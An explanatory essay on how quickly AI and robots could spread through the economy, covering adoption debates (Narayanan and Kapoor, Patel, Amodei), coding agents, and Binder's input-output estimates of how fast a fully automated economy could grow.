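Workers rarely use generative AI for many kinds of physical work. In the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, nobody reported using it to drive trucks, present menus to customers or collect biological specimens from patients. Automating those tasks takes machines, which have spread much more slowly than generative AI.

A factory installed the first industrial robot, the Unimate, in 1961. Sixty years later, Goldschlag notes, only 12% of American manufacturing plants used robots, although 31% of plants making transport equipment, such as cars, did. Yearly production roughly indicates how many new robots factories install. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, and that production had been growing by only about 9% a year.

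Humanoid production is growing far faster, but few of the robots do productive work. The research firm Interact Analysis estimates that manufacturers made more than 20,000 humanoids in 2025, somewhat more than other trackers counted, and that customers used only about 10% in real applications. Most of the rest went to research, data collection and entertainment. *Humanoid Robot Production Surged Tenfold in 2025, But Commercial Deployments Remain Limited* (Marco Wang, 2026) describes most of the real applications as small trials, driven largely by government subsidies, strategic investments and partnerships between suppliers.

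Ten per cent of 20,000 is about 2,000 robots, or one for every 285 robotic arms made that year. That is still far more than the few dozen humanoids in real applications in 2024. But commercial demand is probably lower than even 2,000, because buyers running subsidised trials haven't yet shown that they would pay the full cost of a robot.

Interact Analysis expects humanoids to become commercially useful on a large scale only after 2032. It forecasts shipments of more than 700,000 a year for real applications by 2035. To reach that level from 2,000 in 2025, shipments would have to double between eight and nine times, or about once every 14 months. Humanoid production is currently growing twice as fast, doubling roughly every seven months.

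The forecast could be too cautious, as many forecasts about AI software were. But getting robots to do useful work has been harder than building them, as Tesla's delays with Optimus show.

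## Would more capable AI spread faster?

People still do only a small part of their work with AI. This may be because firms are slow to adopt what AI can already do, or because AI cannot yet do most of what firms need. If firms are slow, a much better model would also take years to spread, but if models are not yet capable enough, use could rise very quickly once a good enough one came out.

The amount of AI use can't show whether capability or adoption is the main limit, because it depends on both. If AI can do 20% of work tasks well enough and people use it for 30% of those, it helps with 6% of all tasks, which is about the level at the end of 2025. If it can do 60% and people use it for 10% of those, the total is also 6%. But full adoption would raise the total to only 20% in the first case, and to 60% in the second.

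### Adoption at human speed

Narayanan and Kapoor think people and institutions determine how fast AI spreads. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of new methods from their development into products and the adoption of those products. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* then divides adoption into two stages. Individuals first learn to use a tool, which tends to happen slowly but predictably. Changes to organisations and laws come next, and are much less certain because many people have to act together. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the harm in delaying an upgrade.

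In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure. Benchmarks measure methods, and user studies measure how much products help the people who use them. Surveys can detect early adoption, but the last stage appears only in economic statistics. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence about the economy.

Even a release to hundreds of millions of people may change little. According to the guide, almost a year after OpenAI began offering "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day.

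Slow adoption could also hold back AI itself. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains the essay's argument that AI has to learn from practice, so each round of progress must wait until the last one is in wide use. The usual reply is that developers can improve some skills, such as programming, entirely in the laboratory, and that an AI trained this way may pick up general skills that help it elsewhere. Progress in programming and mathematics since then is consistent with the first of these claims.

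Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if it improves rapidly, and they don't expect it to stop improving. They wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their theory, which makes the theory hard to test. But they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

### Patel and Byrnes: the models lack something

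The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks slow diffusion is mostly an excuse. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called it "cope" and argued that the models lacked abilities most jobs require, above all the ability to learn on the job.

Patel describes a dinner with a biologist who had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said this was a textbook problem and training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point. A human colleague doesn't need one training project for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task. Most jobs contain many such tasks, and they change from day to day, so no fixed set of skills covers even one job.

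Patel also notes that AI developers were paying for practice environments in which models learned to browse the web or use Excel, which would make little sense if models were about to learn such things by themselves. This is suggestive at best because, as Patel concedes, it's efficient to teach a common tool once instead of having every copy learn it separately.

Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy immediately. Byrnes argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, could do whatever they do. Patel thinks AGI would be even easier to take on than a person, since it could read a company's files in minutes and share what it learned with every other copy.

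Patel's main evidence is revenue. He put AI companies' revenue at about a ten-thousandth of the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year. The gap has since narrowed. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion a year by July 2026, about a five-hundredth of the $50 trillion that Patel gives for all wages. Revenue also understates how much work AI does, because competition can push its price far below a wage. If AI did all the world's paid work at 2% of the cost of people, its suppliers would earn only $1 trillion a year.

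Patel's doubts are about the next few years. He expected AGI within a decade or two, and thought AI might take another 5 to 10 years to learn on the job as well as humans do.

### Amodei: fast, but not instant

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a position between the two when Patel interviewed him in February 2026 for *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He agreed that AGI did not exist yet, but said slow diffusion was also a real cause of delay. He described two fast exponential curves, one for what the models can do and a second, behind the first, for their spread through the economy. He said this spread was "much faster than any previous technology", but had limits.

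His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which any developer can set up easily, but which individual developers and young start-ups still adopt many months before a large food company does. The large company's lawyers have to approve the product, and it has to pass security checks. The company's leaders have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, and then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will get it. Some large companies wanted it so much that they were taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing process.

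This is good evidence that ability isn't the only limit, since both kinds of company can buy the same model. But the evidence comes from the model's seller, and it shows a delay of months, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on much longer delays.

Amodei and Patel also disagreed about learning on the job. Patel had spent years trying to get models to do simple jobs, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. The models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he couldn't coach them to do better as he would an employee. Amodei replied that this was not one of the main complaints he saw about Claude Code. Patel thought programming was unusual, because the code base contains so much of what a worker needs to know. Amodei took this as support for his view, since a model can read the code base and skip the months a new engineer would need to learn it.

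Amodei guessed that AI as able as "a country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away, and that trillions of dollars in revenue would follow one or two years later, or five at most. He has a large stake in the length of that second delay. When Patel asked why Anthropic didn't buy far more computing capacity if it believed its own forecasts, Amodei replied that if he bought $1 trillion of it for a year in which revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

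He expected growth of 3- to 10-fold a year even once revenue was in the hundreds of billions. Anthropic's revenue hasn't reached that level, but in the third quarter of 2026 it was twelve times that of a year earlier. It grew 47% from the previous quarter, which compounds to about 4.7-fold a year. Scarce computing capacity and lower prices may account for some of this slowdown, so it doesn't show that customers were adopting more slowly.

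### How far the comparison with immigrants holds

Immigrants join an economy already organised for human workers, with job descriptions, contracts and someone to show them round. An AI that can use a computer as a person does can fit into much of this. Amodei recalled that Anthropic's models scored about 15% on OSWorld, a test of computer use, when the company first released that capability, and 65 to 70% about fifteen months later.

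A new employee also has to get to know the firm. AI has an enormous advantage with anything on file, but it has to learn the rest by asking questions and remembering the answers. On this point, the comparison assumes that AI can learn this way, which Patel says it can't.

Trust could speed up or slow down the spread of more capable AI. Employers often hire badly because they can't tell good applicants from poor ones, but a firm that has tested one copy of a model knows a good deal about all the others. However, the copies also share their faults, so a model could make the same mistake in every office that uses it, whereas a careless clerk does damage in only one. A sensible firm might therefore want more evidence before it gives the model any authority.

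An AI can request an account, but a person has to decide which records it may see and how much it may spend. Firms usually give new staff access within days, but they know roughly what access a new accountant needs and can hold the accountant responsible for misusing it.

The comparison between AI and human immigrants is weakest on legal standing. A person can sign a contract, hold a professional licence and answer for mistakes in court, but an AI can't, however capable it is, so its owner or user has to take responsibility. Licensing rules also delay human immigrants. An excellent foreign surgeon can spend years requalifying, so even skilled people join an economy "immediately" only in work that needs no licence.

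*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) accepts the comparison and adds that a few years of diffusion hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair if the question is whether the economy will eventually change, but those years matter a great deal to a government that wants to know how long it would have to respond after AGI arrives.

### When millions arrive at once

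Some delays don't get longer when millions of AI workers arrive at once. A million firms can each decide in the same month whether to take on their first AI worker, because each firm has its own managers. But regulators and courts serve everyone, so cases would queue up there.

Managers' attention could also run short. Hardware built through 2027 might support 100 million agents. If each agent needed one hour of human direction a week, directing them all would occupy 2.5 million people full time. If each needed ten hours, it would take 25 million people. A model that needs less supervision could therefore spread much faster, even if it did the work no better.

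Patel expects AI agents to pass on what they learn to all the other copies, which would give them a large advantage over a wave of immigrants, who each have to learn a job separately. Patel also expects diminishing returns, with the first thousand agents doing a consultant's work each learning a great deal and the next thousand learning less.

Immigrants also spend their wages, which creates work for others. In the comments on his post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes argued that a growing population of AIs would raise both supply and demand, as a growing human population does. A reader objected that AIs don't consume anything for its own sake. Byrnes replied that they could spend on ambitious projects, as Jeff Bezos does on rockets, and that this supports an economy just as well as spending on films does. The reader answered that if AIs spend on behalf of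 their owners, demand still depends on what the owners want.

In the short run, the reader seems to be right. A million AI accountants would not need any accounting done for them, so firms would use them only if they replaced human accountants or made accounting so cheap that firms wanted more of it.

### AI as its own integrator

AI could remove some of these delays by doing the integration work. Suppose a firm takes twelve months to bring in a new system, with nine months spent on work such as writing software and three spent waiting for approvals. If AI does the work ten times faster, the project takes 3.9 months. If AI does it a hundred times faster, the project still takes 3.1 months, because the approvals take as long as before.

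The evidence is strongest for writing the connecting software, since coding agents already write a great deal of code. Amodei said a model can rewrite an old program that stands in its way, but that somebody still has to tell it to. Coding agents also haven't changed some habits one would expect them to change. *The Gap Between Coding Agent Capabilities & Reality* points out that companies could now have agents write a separate, faster app for each operating system. Anthropic still builds its Claude app with Electron, a framework that lets one program run on all of them. Perhaps several versions would cost too much to maintain, even if they were cheap to write.

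There is much less evidence that AI can redesign a firm's processes. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, OpenAI has sent engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and to work directly with farmers on fitting AI advice about pesticides into their work. OpenAI presumably would not have sent them if the models of 2025 could have done this by themselves.

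Where users need training, AI may help most by removing the need for it. ChatGPT's users once had to choose a thinking model, and few did. GPT-5 made the choice automatically, and the use of thinking models rose sharply. This is better evidence for good product design than for AI's ability to teach, but it shows that a supplier can sometimes shorten a delay that seemed to come from human habit.

### New firms with no old methods

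A new firm can avoid most of the reorganising. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) contrasts the slow adoption of AI inside existing institutions with the possibility that new firms will displace them, a process economists associate with Joseph Schumpeter. The comparison with immigrants applies here too, since they are nearly twice as likely as native-born Americans to start businesses, according to Human Progress' *High-Skilled Immigration Is Key to America’s Success*.

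Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* reports that many of the best AI start-ups earn more than $1 million in revenue per employee and use AI agents to run their own businesses. Sequoia is a venture capital firm that profits when people believe in such companies, and it was describing only the best of them. Revenue per employee also makes a start-up look more productive than it is if it pays another company for its models, because part of its revenue goes to that company.

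Displacement takes time even when the new firms are better. If they start with 1% of a market that isn't growing and double their sales every year, they take about five and a half years to reach half of it. Many of them also sell to large companies, so they have to wait for the same legal and security reviews that delay Claude Code.

### Coding agents after November 2025

A sudden improvement in AI can test whether its use was limited by its ability or by people's habits and institutions. If ability was the limit, people who already have access should take up the newly possible work within months. Otherwise, use should keep rising at about its old pace.

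Programming went through such a change in the winter of 2025–26. In *November Inflection*, Fowler dates it to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and quotes a programmer who thought the models had crossed "an invisible capability line". Over the next few months, coding agents went from an interesting tool to the normal way of working for many developers. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport surveyed more than 300 developers that winter, and most had moved from writing code to instructing agents. Developers who answer a survey about AI may be more enthusiastic about it than other developers.

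Attention to Claude Code rose just as steeply. Montalenti (*It's official*, 2026) counted about 100 mentions of it in stories submitted to Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, during six weeks of mid-2025, and more than 1,000 during the first six weeks of 2026.

So in programming, at least, Patel seems to have been largely right about what had kept people from using AI more. Spare time also mattered. Fowler notes that the Christmas break gave people who had been too busy a chance to try the new models.

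Jobs have changed much less than working habits. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI speeds up execution, but people still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. Both tasks also require a deep understanding of the code and the business, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) explains. In March 2025, New York began asking companies that file notice of mass layoffs whether AI was a reason. Willison (2026) discusses the essay's evidence from the first year of these filings and concludes that the data still don't support the idea that AI is causing mass unemployment.

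Narayanan and Kapoor infer that most other professions are even safer than programming, since few regulations protect programmers. That doesn't follow if programmers still have jobs because the agents aren't good enough yet. Deciding what to build is partly a skill, because it takes knowledge of what customers want, and a better model could learn it. But it also takes authority, as does being accountable, and a model wouldn't gain authority by becoming more skilled. The real disagreement is probably over how much of the outer layers is skill and how much is authority, and slow job losses in 2026 are compatible with either answer.

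Programming is also a favourable case for fast adoption, because developers can often choose their own tools and automatic tests catch many mistakes. Across the economy, the share of American firms using AI grew faster after May 2026 but did not jump, and most users still apply it to few of their tasks. Other work may be harder for AI, or other workplaces may be slower to change.

A fairer test would be how quickly firms adopted a model that could learn an ordinary office job from a few weeks of corrections. If insurers and food distributors adopted it as quickly as programmers adopted coding agents, the immigrant comparison would hold for much of the economy. If start-ups used it for everything while large firms with the same access and kind of work took years to follow, Narayanan and Kapoor would have the better explanation.

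## How fast a fully automated physical economy could grow

Even if offices adopt AI quickly, physical output can grow only as fast as the economy adds factories, mines and power plants and finds people to run them. Finding the people has always been slower than adding the equipment. If a country doubled its lathes but not its machinists, many of the new lathes would stand idle, so owners stop buying lathes long before the number doubles.

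If AI could do all the planning and robots could do all the physical work, the supply of human workers would no longer limit growth, because factories could build the robots to work in the next factories. Mines, smelters, power plants and factories would together have to be able to produce another set of themselves without human labour, but no single robot would have to copy itself. Output would then grow exponentially until something else ran short.

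The growth rate of a fully automated physical economy depends on how long its machines take to build an equivalent set of machines, and on how much of their time they spend doing so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives an example. Suppose automated factories could double their number in two years if they built only more factories, but a quarter of them make other goods. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, so it doubles about every two and a half years.

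### Two quick estimates

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, describes three stages. AI first directs human manual workers, then robots replace them, and eventually very small machines build larger ones. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the first stage alone could raise physical output about tenfold, through better instructions for each worker, better-run firms and office workers moving into manual jobs. That looks high because they assume AI would make the average firm as productive as the top firms, which they put at three times the average. Part of that gap comes from factors such as location and pricing, which better management can't copy.

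For the second stage, they estimated how fast robots and other machines could double in number with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it. One method divides the value of capital by what it produces in a year. American manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and produced $2.6 trillion of value (the essay misprints both figures as billions):

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

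This estimate ignores the time it takes to build factories and the cost of whatever replaces human labour. But automated factories could run day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar think very capable AI management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a doubling time of about a year or less.

Their other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. They assume a robot would do the work of six, because it would work three times as many hours and produce twice as much per hour. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, enough to cover a price of $100,000 in five months.

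Robots could not double in number that fast, because the price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory. If the maker spreads the cost of a factory over ten years, doubling output within one year makes that charge ten times as large. Builders would also have to build new factories in weeks. These problems mostly go away at a doubling time of about two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year or less, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. The essay is inconsistent about what this means in practice, since they end its appendix by expecting "a few years".

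A more basic problem with the five-month figure is that it leaves out the machines, materials and electricity a robot needs to earn $240,000 a year. The first robots could take over existing workplaces, but once those had enough robots, another would be worth little until somebody built a new workplace. The first method is better because it includes the factories, though it still leaves out the mines, power plants and railways they depend on.

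### Counting what every industry needs

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses input-output tables in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). In these tables, the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

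The calculation is easiest to follow for an economy with a single industry that makes everything, including its own equipment. If it reinvests all its output, it grows at the rate

g = (1 − a − d) / b

For each dollar of annual output, a is the value of the materials and parts used, d is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and b is the capital needed. If a is 0.5, d is 0.1 and b is 0.8, 40 cents of each dollar can go into new capital, and the economy grows at 0.4/0.8, or 0.5 a year.

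A real economy has many industries, and each needs its own mix of materials and equipment. Binder used 398 of them, which turns the formula into a set of equations:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The list x gives the output of every industry, and the tables A, D and B give the materials, replacements and capital that each industry needs from all the others. Only one growth rate lets all industries expand in step with no output left over. This is the self-reproduction rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to find it. It is the fastest an economy can keep growing with given production methods if it reinvests everything. Solving for this rate also gives the mix of industries that can sustain it.

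The table shows Binder's results as he adds one complication at a time. In the last column, every plant runs around the clock, with realistic pauses for maintenance. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate. At a rate of 0.56 a year, output rises by 75% in a year.

| Growth rate per year (doubling time) | Factories used as now | Factories used around the clock |
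|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) |
| Mining and energy also become more expensive | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) |
| New equipment and buildings take time to deliver | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |

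Having to build robots and computers to replace the workers lowers the growth rate surprisingly little. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 to make and does $260,000 of work a year, valued at $30 an hour. For the AI, he uses a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power, which implies that one $425,000 server (including its share of the data centre) replaces more than a hundred workers. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he assumes, and factories are used as they are now, the growth rate falls from 0.56 to 0.33 a year and doubling takes 2.1 years.

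That test doesn't cover the full uncertainty about computing, because the brain estimate spans four orders of magnitude. In reply to readers, Binder agreed that growth could be much slower if AI needed a thousand times as much computing, but he expected the problem to be brief because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

In the mix of industries that grows fastest, robots make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Construction rises from 4.7% of American output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Most of the capital is still ordinary buildings and equipment, so the economy takes about a year to double even though each robot pays for itself in about six weeks.

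Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for rich countries besides the United States, using coarser data, and got 0.39 a year for Germany, 0.50 for Japan and 0.68 for France. The American figure on the same data was 0.54, so the United States isn't a special case.

### Construction lags and consumption

A construction lag matters more the faster an economy grows. The steel in a half-built factory produces nothing until the factory is finished, and in an economy that doubles every year, that steel could have gone into machines that were already making more machines.

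Suppose that all new capital starts work L years after the economy produces it, and that growth without the lag would be g0. The capital that starts work today comes from the output of L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of exp(−gL). The actual growth rate g therefore has to satisfy

g = g0 × exp(−gL)

A one-year lag lowers the growth rate from g0 = 0.79 to g of about 0.49, and raises the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years. A two-year lag lowers g only to about 0.37, because each year of delay forgoes less growth when growth is slower.

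In Binder's full model, a one-year lag that applies only to buildings and other structures lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.60. The average lag is about half the construction time, since builders use some materials on the first day and others on the last. Most factories now take one to two years to build, so a lag of six months to a year is realistic. The table uses a one-month lag for equipment and a six-month lag for structures, and the lag for structures is at the fast end of that range. But Binder expects robot crews working around the clock to finish construction in three to six months.

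An economy that consumes half of what it could reinvest grows at about half the rate, so 0.79 a year becomes roughly 0.4 and doubling takes about 21 months. People aren't much worse off for long, because their consumption also doubles every 21 months. For the last row of the table, Binder used a standard economic model of how much people would choose to save, which also gave about half.

People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and much of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder argues that we can't infer from this how much they would consume after full automation, because building many more factories today would be pointless with nobody to staff them. He also expects competition to push saving up. If two countries start equal with a rate of 0.8, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first produces more than twice as much after two years.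 Competition could plausibly have this effect on rivals preparing for war, but voters in a rich democracy might well prefer to consume more of the gains immediately.

### Getting there from today's economy

The self-reproduction rate describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and today's economy has far too few machine shops and far too many restaurants. Binder first estimated the length of the transition with a simple model. Investors divert a share s of national output Y into a new sector that robots run entirely, and this sector reinvests everything it makes. If K is its capital, then

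dK/dt = gK + sY

The first term is the sector's own growth, and the second is the money coming in from outside. Starting from nothing, with Y constant, the solution is

K(t) = (sY/g) × (exp(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If each dollar of yearly output needs k dollars of capital, this happens when K reaches kY. Solving for the time gives

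T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

About 13% of American output goes into new structures, equipment and housing, so investors could divert at most roughly that much without cutting consumption. If they divert all of it (s = 0.13), with g = 0.6 and k = 3, close to the American ratio of capital to output, the first doubling takes 4.5 years. If they divert only 0.1% of output, it takes 12.5 years. Binder's own results are about five and twelve years.

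Cutting the outside investment, s, by a factor of 130 less than triples the time until the economy first doubles, because s appears only inside the logarithm. A small automated sector that keeps doubling catches up with the rest of the economy within a decade or so. The second doubling is much faster, taking another 1.8 years at 13%, because by then the automated sector is already as large as the rest of the economy.

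The simple model assumes a dollar of investment can buy whatever the new sector needs. In practice, the country would have too few machine tools for sale. Binder therefore also modelled 71 industries separately, each limited by the equipment it already has. He kept everyone's consumption at today's level and had the model find the fastest route to rapid growth.

Machinery and metals double within months because both industries are small today compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and needs a lot of capital, so Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of progress. The table shows how many years after full automation utility output reaches each level.

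| Output of utilities | Factories used as now | Factories used around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

With realistic lags and saving, the first doubling takes about four to five years even if factories run around the clock. If people save half of output and new capital takes six months to start work, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3. If they save 30% and the lag is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70% doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

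Scrapping houses and shops for their materials would save a few months at most. People still use most of them, and a demolished house contains little that a factory needs.

In the early years, Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise and more people might work in factories than before. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. However, his tables group precision gears with other machinery, so the model can't represent a shortage of the kind of parts that limit Denain and Rivière's estimates for humanoids.

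### Chips, metals and oil

A similar problem could arise with computer chips. One reader of Binder's series thought that doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle to growth, because the industry is extremely complex and its plants take years to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that the industry could compensate for long lead times by building more capacity.

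A part that makes up a small share of costs can still be a bottleneck if it is hard to make in quantity. If a chip plant takes three and a half years to build and the economy doubles every year, builders have to plan for about 11 times today's demand (2^3.5). Binder conceded that he hadn't studied chips in detail and that his tables could hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. The reader thought a bottleneck might appear only around the fourth doubling, when the economy would already be many times its present size.

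Metals look like a less serious constraint. Iron, the main one, is so plentiful that even at ten times today's extraction, mining it would take at most 1.4 times as much capital per tonne. Copper is harder to replace in large quantities. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would mean mining about as much copper as in all of history so far. The ore would fall from about 0.5% copper today to 0.37%, so miners would have to process more rock and would need about 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of metal. For an economy ten times today's size, they would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne.

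In ore with less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. A very large solar economy would face this problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that raising the world's energy use a hundredfold with today's solar plants would require 20 billion tonnes of copper, about three times all known and estimated resources. Long before then, manufacturers would presumably switch to aluminium for most wiring. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Binder estimates that poorer ores across all metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

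Oil would run out much sooner. The world has extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that building today's capital stock took roughly 500 billion barrels. Doubling that stock would take 700 billion to 1 trillion, including the fuel that vehicles and factories burn in the meantime. An economy five times today's size would need 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, more than remains. Gas would last for several more doublings and coal for longer, but burning them at that rate would do enormous damage to the climate.

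Running everything on electricity from other sources instead takes more capital. With costs projected for 2030 and factories running around the clock, the growth rate drops from 0.79 to 0.50 if the power is nuclear, and to 0.45 if it comes from solar panels with four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive, so the solar figure is too high. At today's costs, he expects a doubling time closer to two years than one. Energy therefore slows growth far more than metals do.

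### Human tasks, buyers and investors

Some work might be hard to automate for a long time, but Binder argues that people whose other tasks have been automated could do it. If one task in 20 still needs a person, production can grow 20-fold before workers run short, and he expects AI to be able to do the remaining tasks by then. If one task in five still needs a person, the limit is fivefold, or a little over two doublings.

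This works only if people can learn the remaining jobs. Millions of former drivers and clerks could soon learn to inspect finished parts, but learning to repair the machines that make advanced chips would take them much longer. A shortage of such specialists could hold back growth much earlier than the 20-fold figure implies.

Several readers of the series asked who would buy all this output. One pointed out that everything produced now is ultimately made because a person wants it, and nobody wants a new car every other day. But in an economy growing at full speed, most customers are other producers. A steel mill sells to a machine maker, which sells to a builder of steel mills. Another reader compared this to building automated factories on an alien planet, where growth doesn't depend on what the local animals want to buy.

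But the owners of these factories must eventually want something from them. Consumer demand could probably justify the first few doublings of output. Binder calculates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. People who had lost their jobs and owned no robots might not be able to pay for it, though. Beyond that point, growth depends more on projects such as arms races, as the readers who defended the idea acknowledged. The doubter's reply that these were special cases and not a normal extension of today's economy seems fair.

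The transition model also assumes a planner who knows that full automation has arrived and directs every industry's investment towards the fastest growth. Real investors would have to guess, so a machine-tool maker might wait a year to see whether demand lasts, and a bank might refuse to lend for a power plant that is useful only if the boom continues. Binder thinks that enormous profits would draw in capital without a planner. They probably would, but with more delays and mistakes than in the model, so the model's dates are the earliest possible under its assumptions.

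Governments might also ban full automation. Binder expects competition between states and countries to undermine such bans, because when output doubles every year, an economy with a two-year lead produces four times as much. A permissive country would still need robots, chips and a great deal of energy to benefit from its rules.

All the calculations assume that machines can do every job in production, at a cost close to Binder's estimate. He defends this assumption by arguing that AI able to do any remote job could also control a robot. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also used them in surgery, so the hardware can do skilled work under intelligent control. But those are a few expensive settings, and Tesla's trouble with durable robot hands suggests that cheap hardware for every setting will be harder. Binder also says that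 current AI isn't close to being able to do any remote job, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

These growth rates are therefore upper limits under particular assumptions and production methods. They aren't predictions of when, or whether, firms will adopt robots on this scale. A reader responding to Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, thought Binder's work showed that such growth was possible but revealed very little about how likely it was. Delays in adoption would lengthen the model's timeline, though Binder expects them to be short because AI workers would fit into firms much as skilled people do.

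### Faster methods of production

The limits would rise if production methods changed. American factories use a lot of durable equipment and few workers, which suits high wages and low interest rates. With cheap robot labour, it would often be better to use more workers and less equipment. A 1947 steel mill employed many more people than a modern one but needed less capital per tonne, and robots could do those people's jobs.

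Automated firms also wouldn't need offices, canteens or payroll departments, and they could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Durability matters less in an economy that doubles every year, because a machine built to last 30 years would do almost all its work after it had become a negligible part of the capital stock. Combining such changes, Binder estimates a self-reproduction rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

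The savings on offices are fairly certain, but those on durability are much less certain because Claude, an AI model, estimated how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be made, and no measurements support its estimates.

Experience would also speed up growth. Using learning curves from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots would double in number between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three last a year each. The next three then take six months each, and the three after those take three months each. If this pattern continued forever, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so something physical has to stop the acceleration. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *the industrial explosion* suggested that learning curves should also depend on the learner's intelligence, which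 would make the early doublings faster.

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the ultimate limit on growth speed. Fruit flies can double in number within days, and rats in about six weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that such examples prove physical things can double very fast, but considers them weak evidence about what AI could build. It calls instead for engineering studies of particular technologies. Binder's study of energy was the only public example it could name that states its assumptions about AI.

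For that study, Binder designed a solar power system that uses as little material as possible and lasts only a year. A present-day solar plant takes about a year to produce the energy that went into making it. His design would take about ten days, counting its storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. Including the factories that make the parts and the construction time, the system could double in about 16 days. It relies on perovskite tandem solar cells, which nobody yet makes on a large scale, and on robots doing all the work with almost no delay between steps.

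Besides energy, an economy has to reproduce its robots, vehicles and chips, which have much longer supply chains than solar panels. Binder thinks they could limit growth more than energy does, but nobody has yet worked out how fast their numbers could double with advanced technology.

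## From adoption to total output

The growth rates of a fully automated economy apply only once machines can do every job in production. Until then, people do part of the work, and that part can limit how fast total output grows. A technology can therefore become common and completely change several occupations while national output grows only slightly faster than before.

### The bottleneck formula

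Suppose a share a of all working time goes to tasks that a new technology makes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The same output then takes (1 − a) + a/s of the original time, so total speed rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If half the work becomes ten times faster, total speed rises 1.8-fold. Even if that half took no time at all, total speed would only double, because the other half would take as long as before. A bottleneck task is one that has not sped up and so limits the output of everything that depends on it. Once a technology is fast, it adds more by spreading to new tasks than by getting faster still. For example, making 80% of the work ten times faster, rather than half, raises total speed 3.6-fold.

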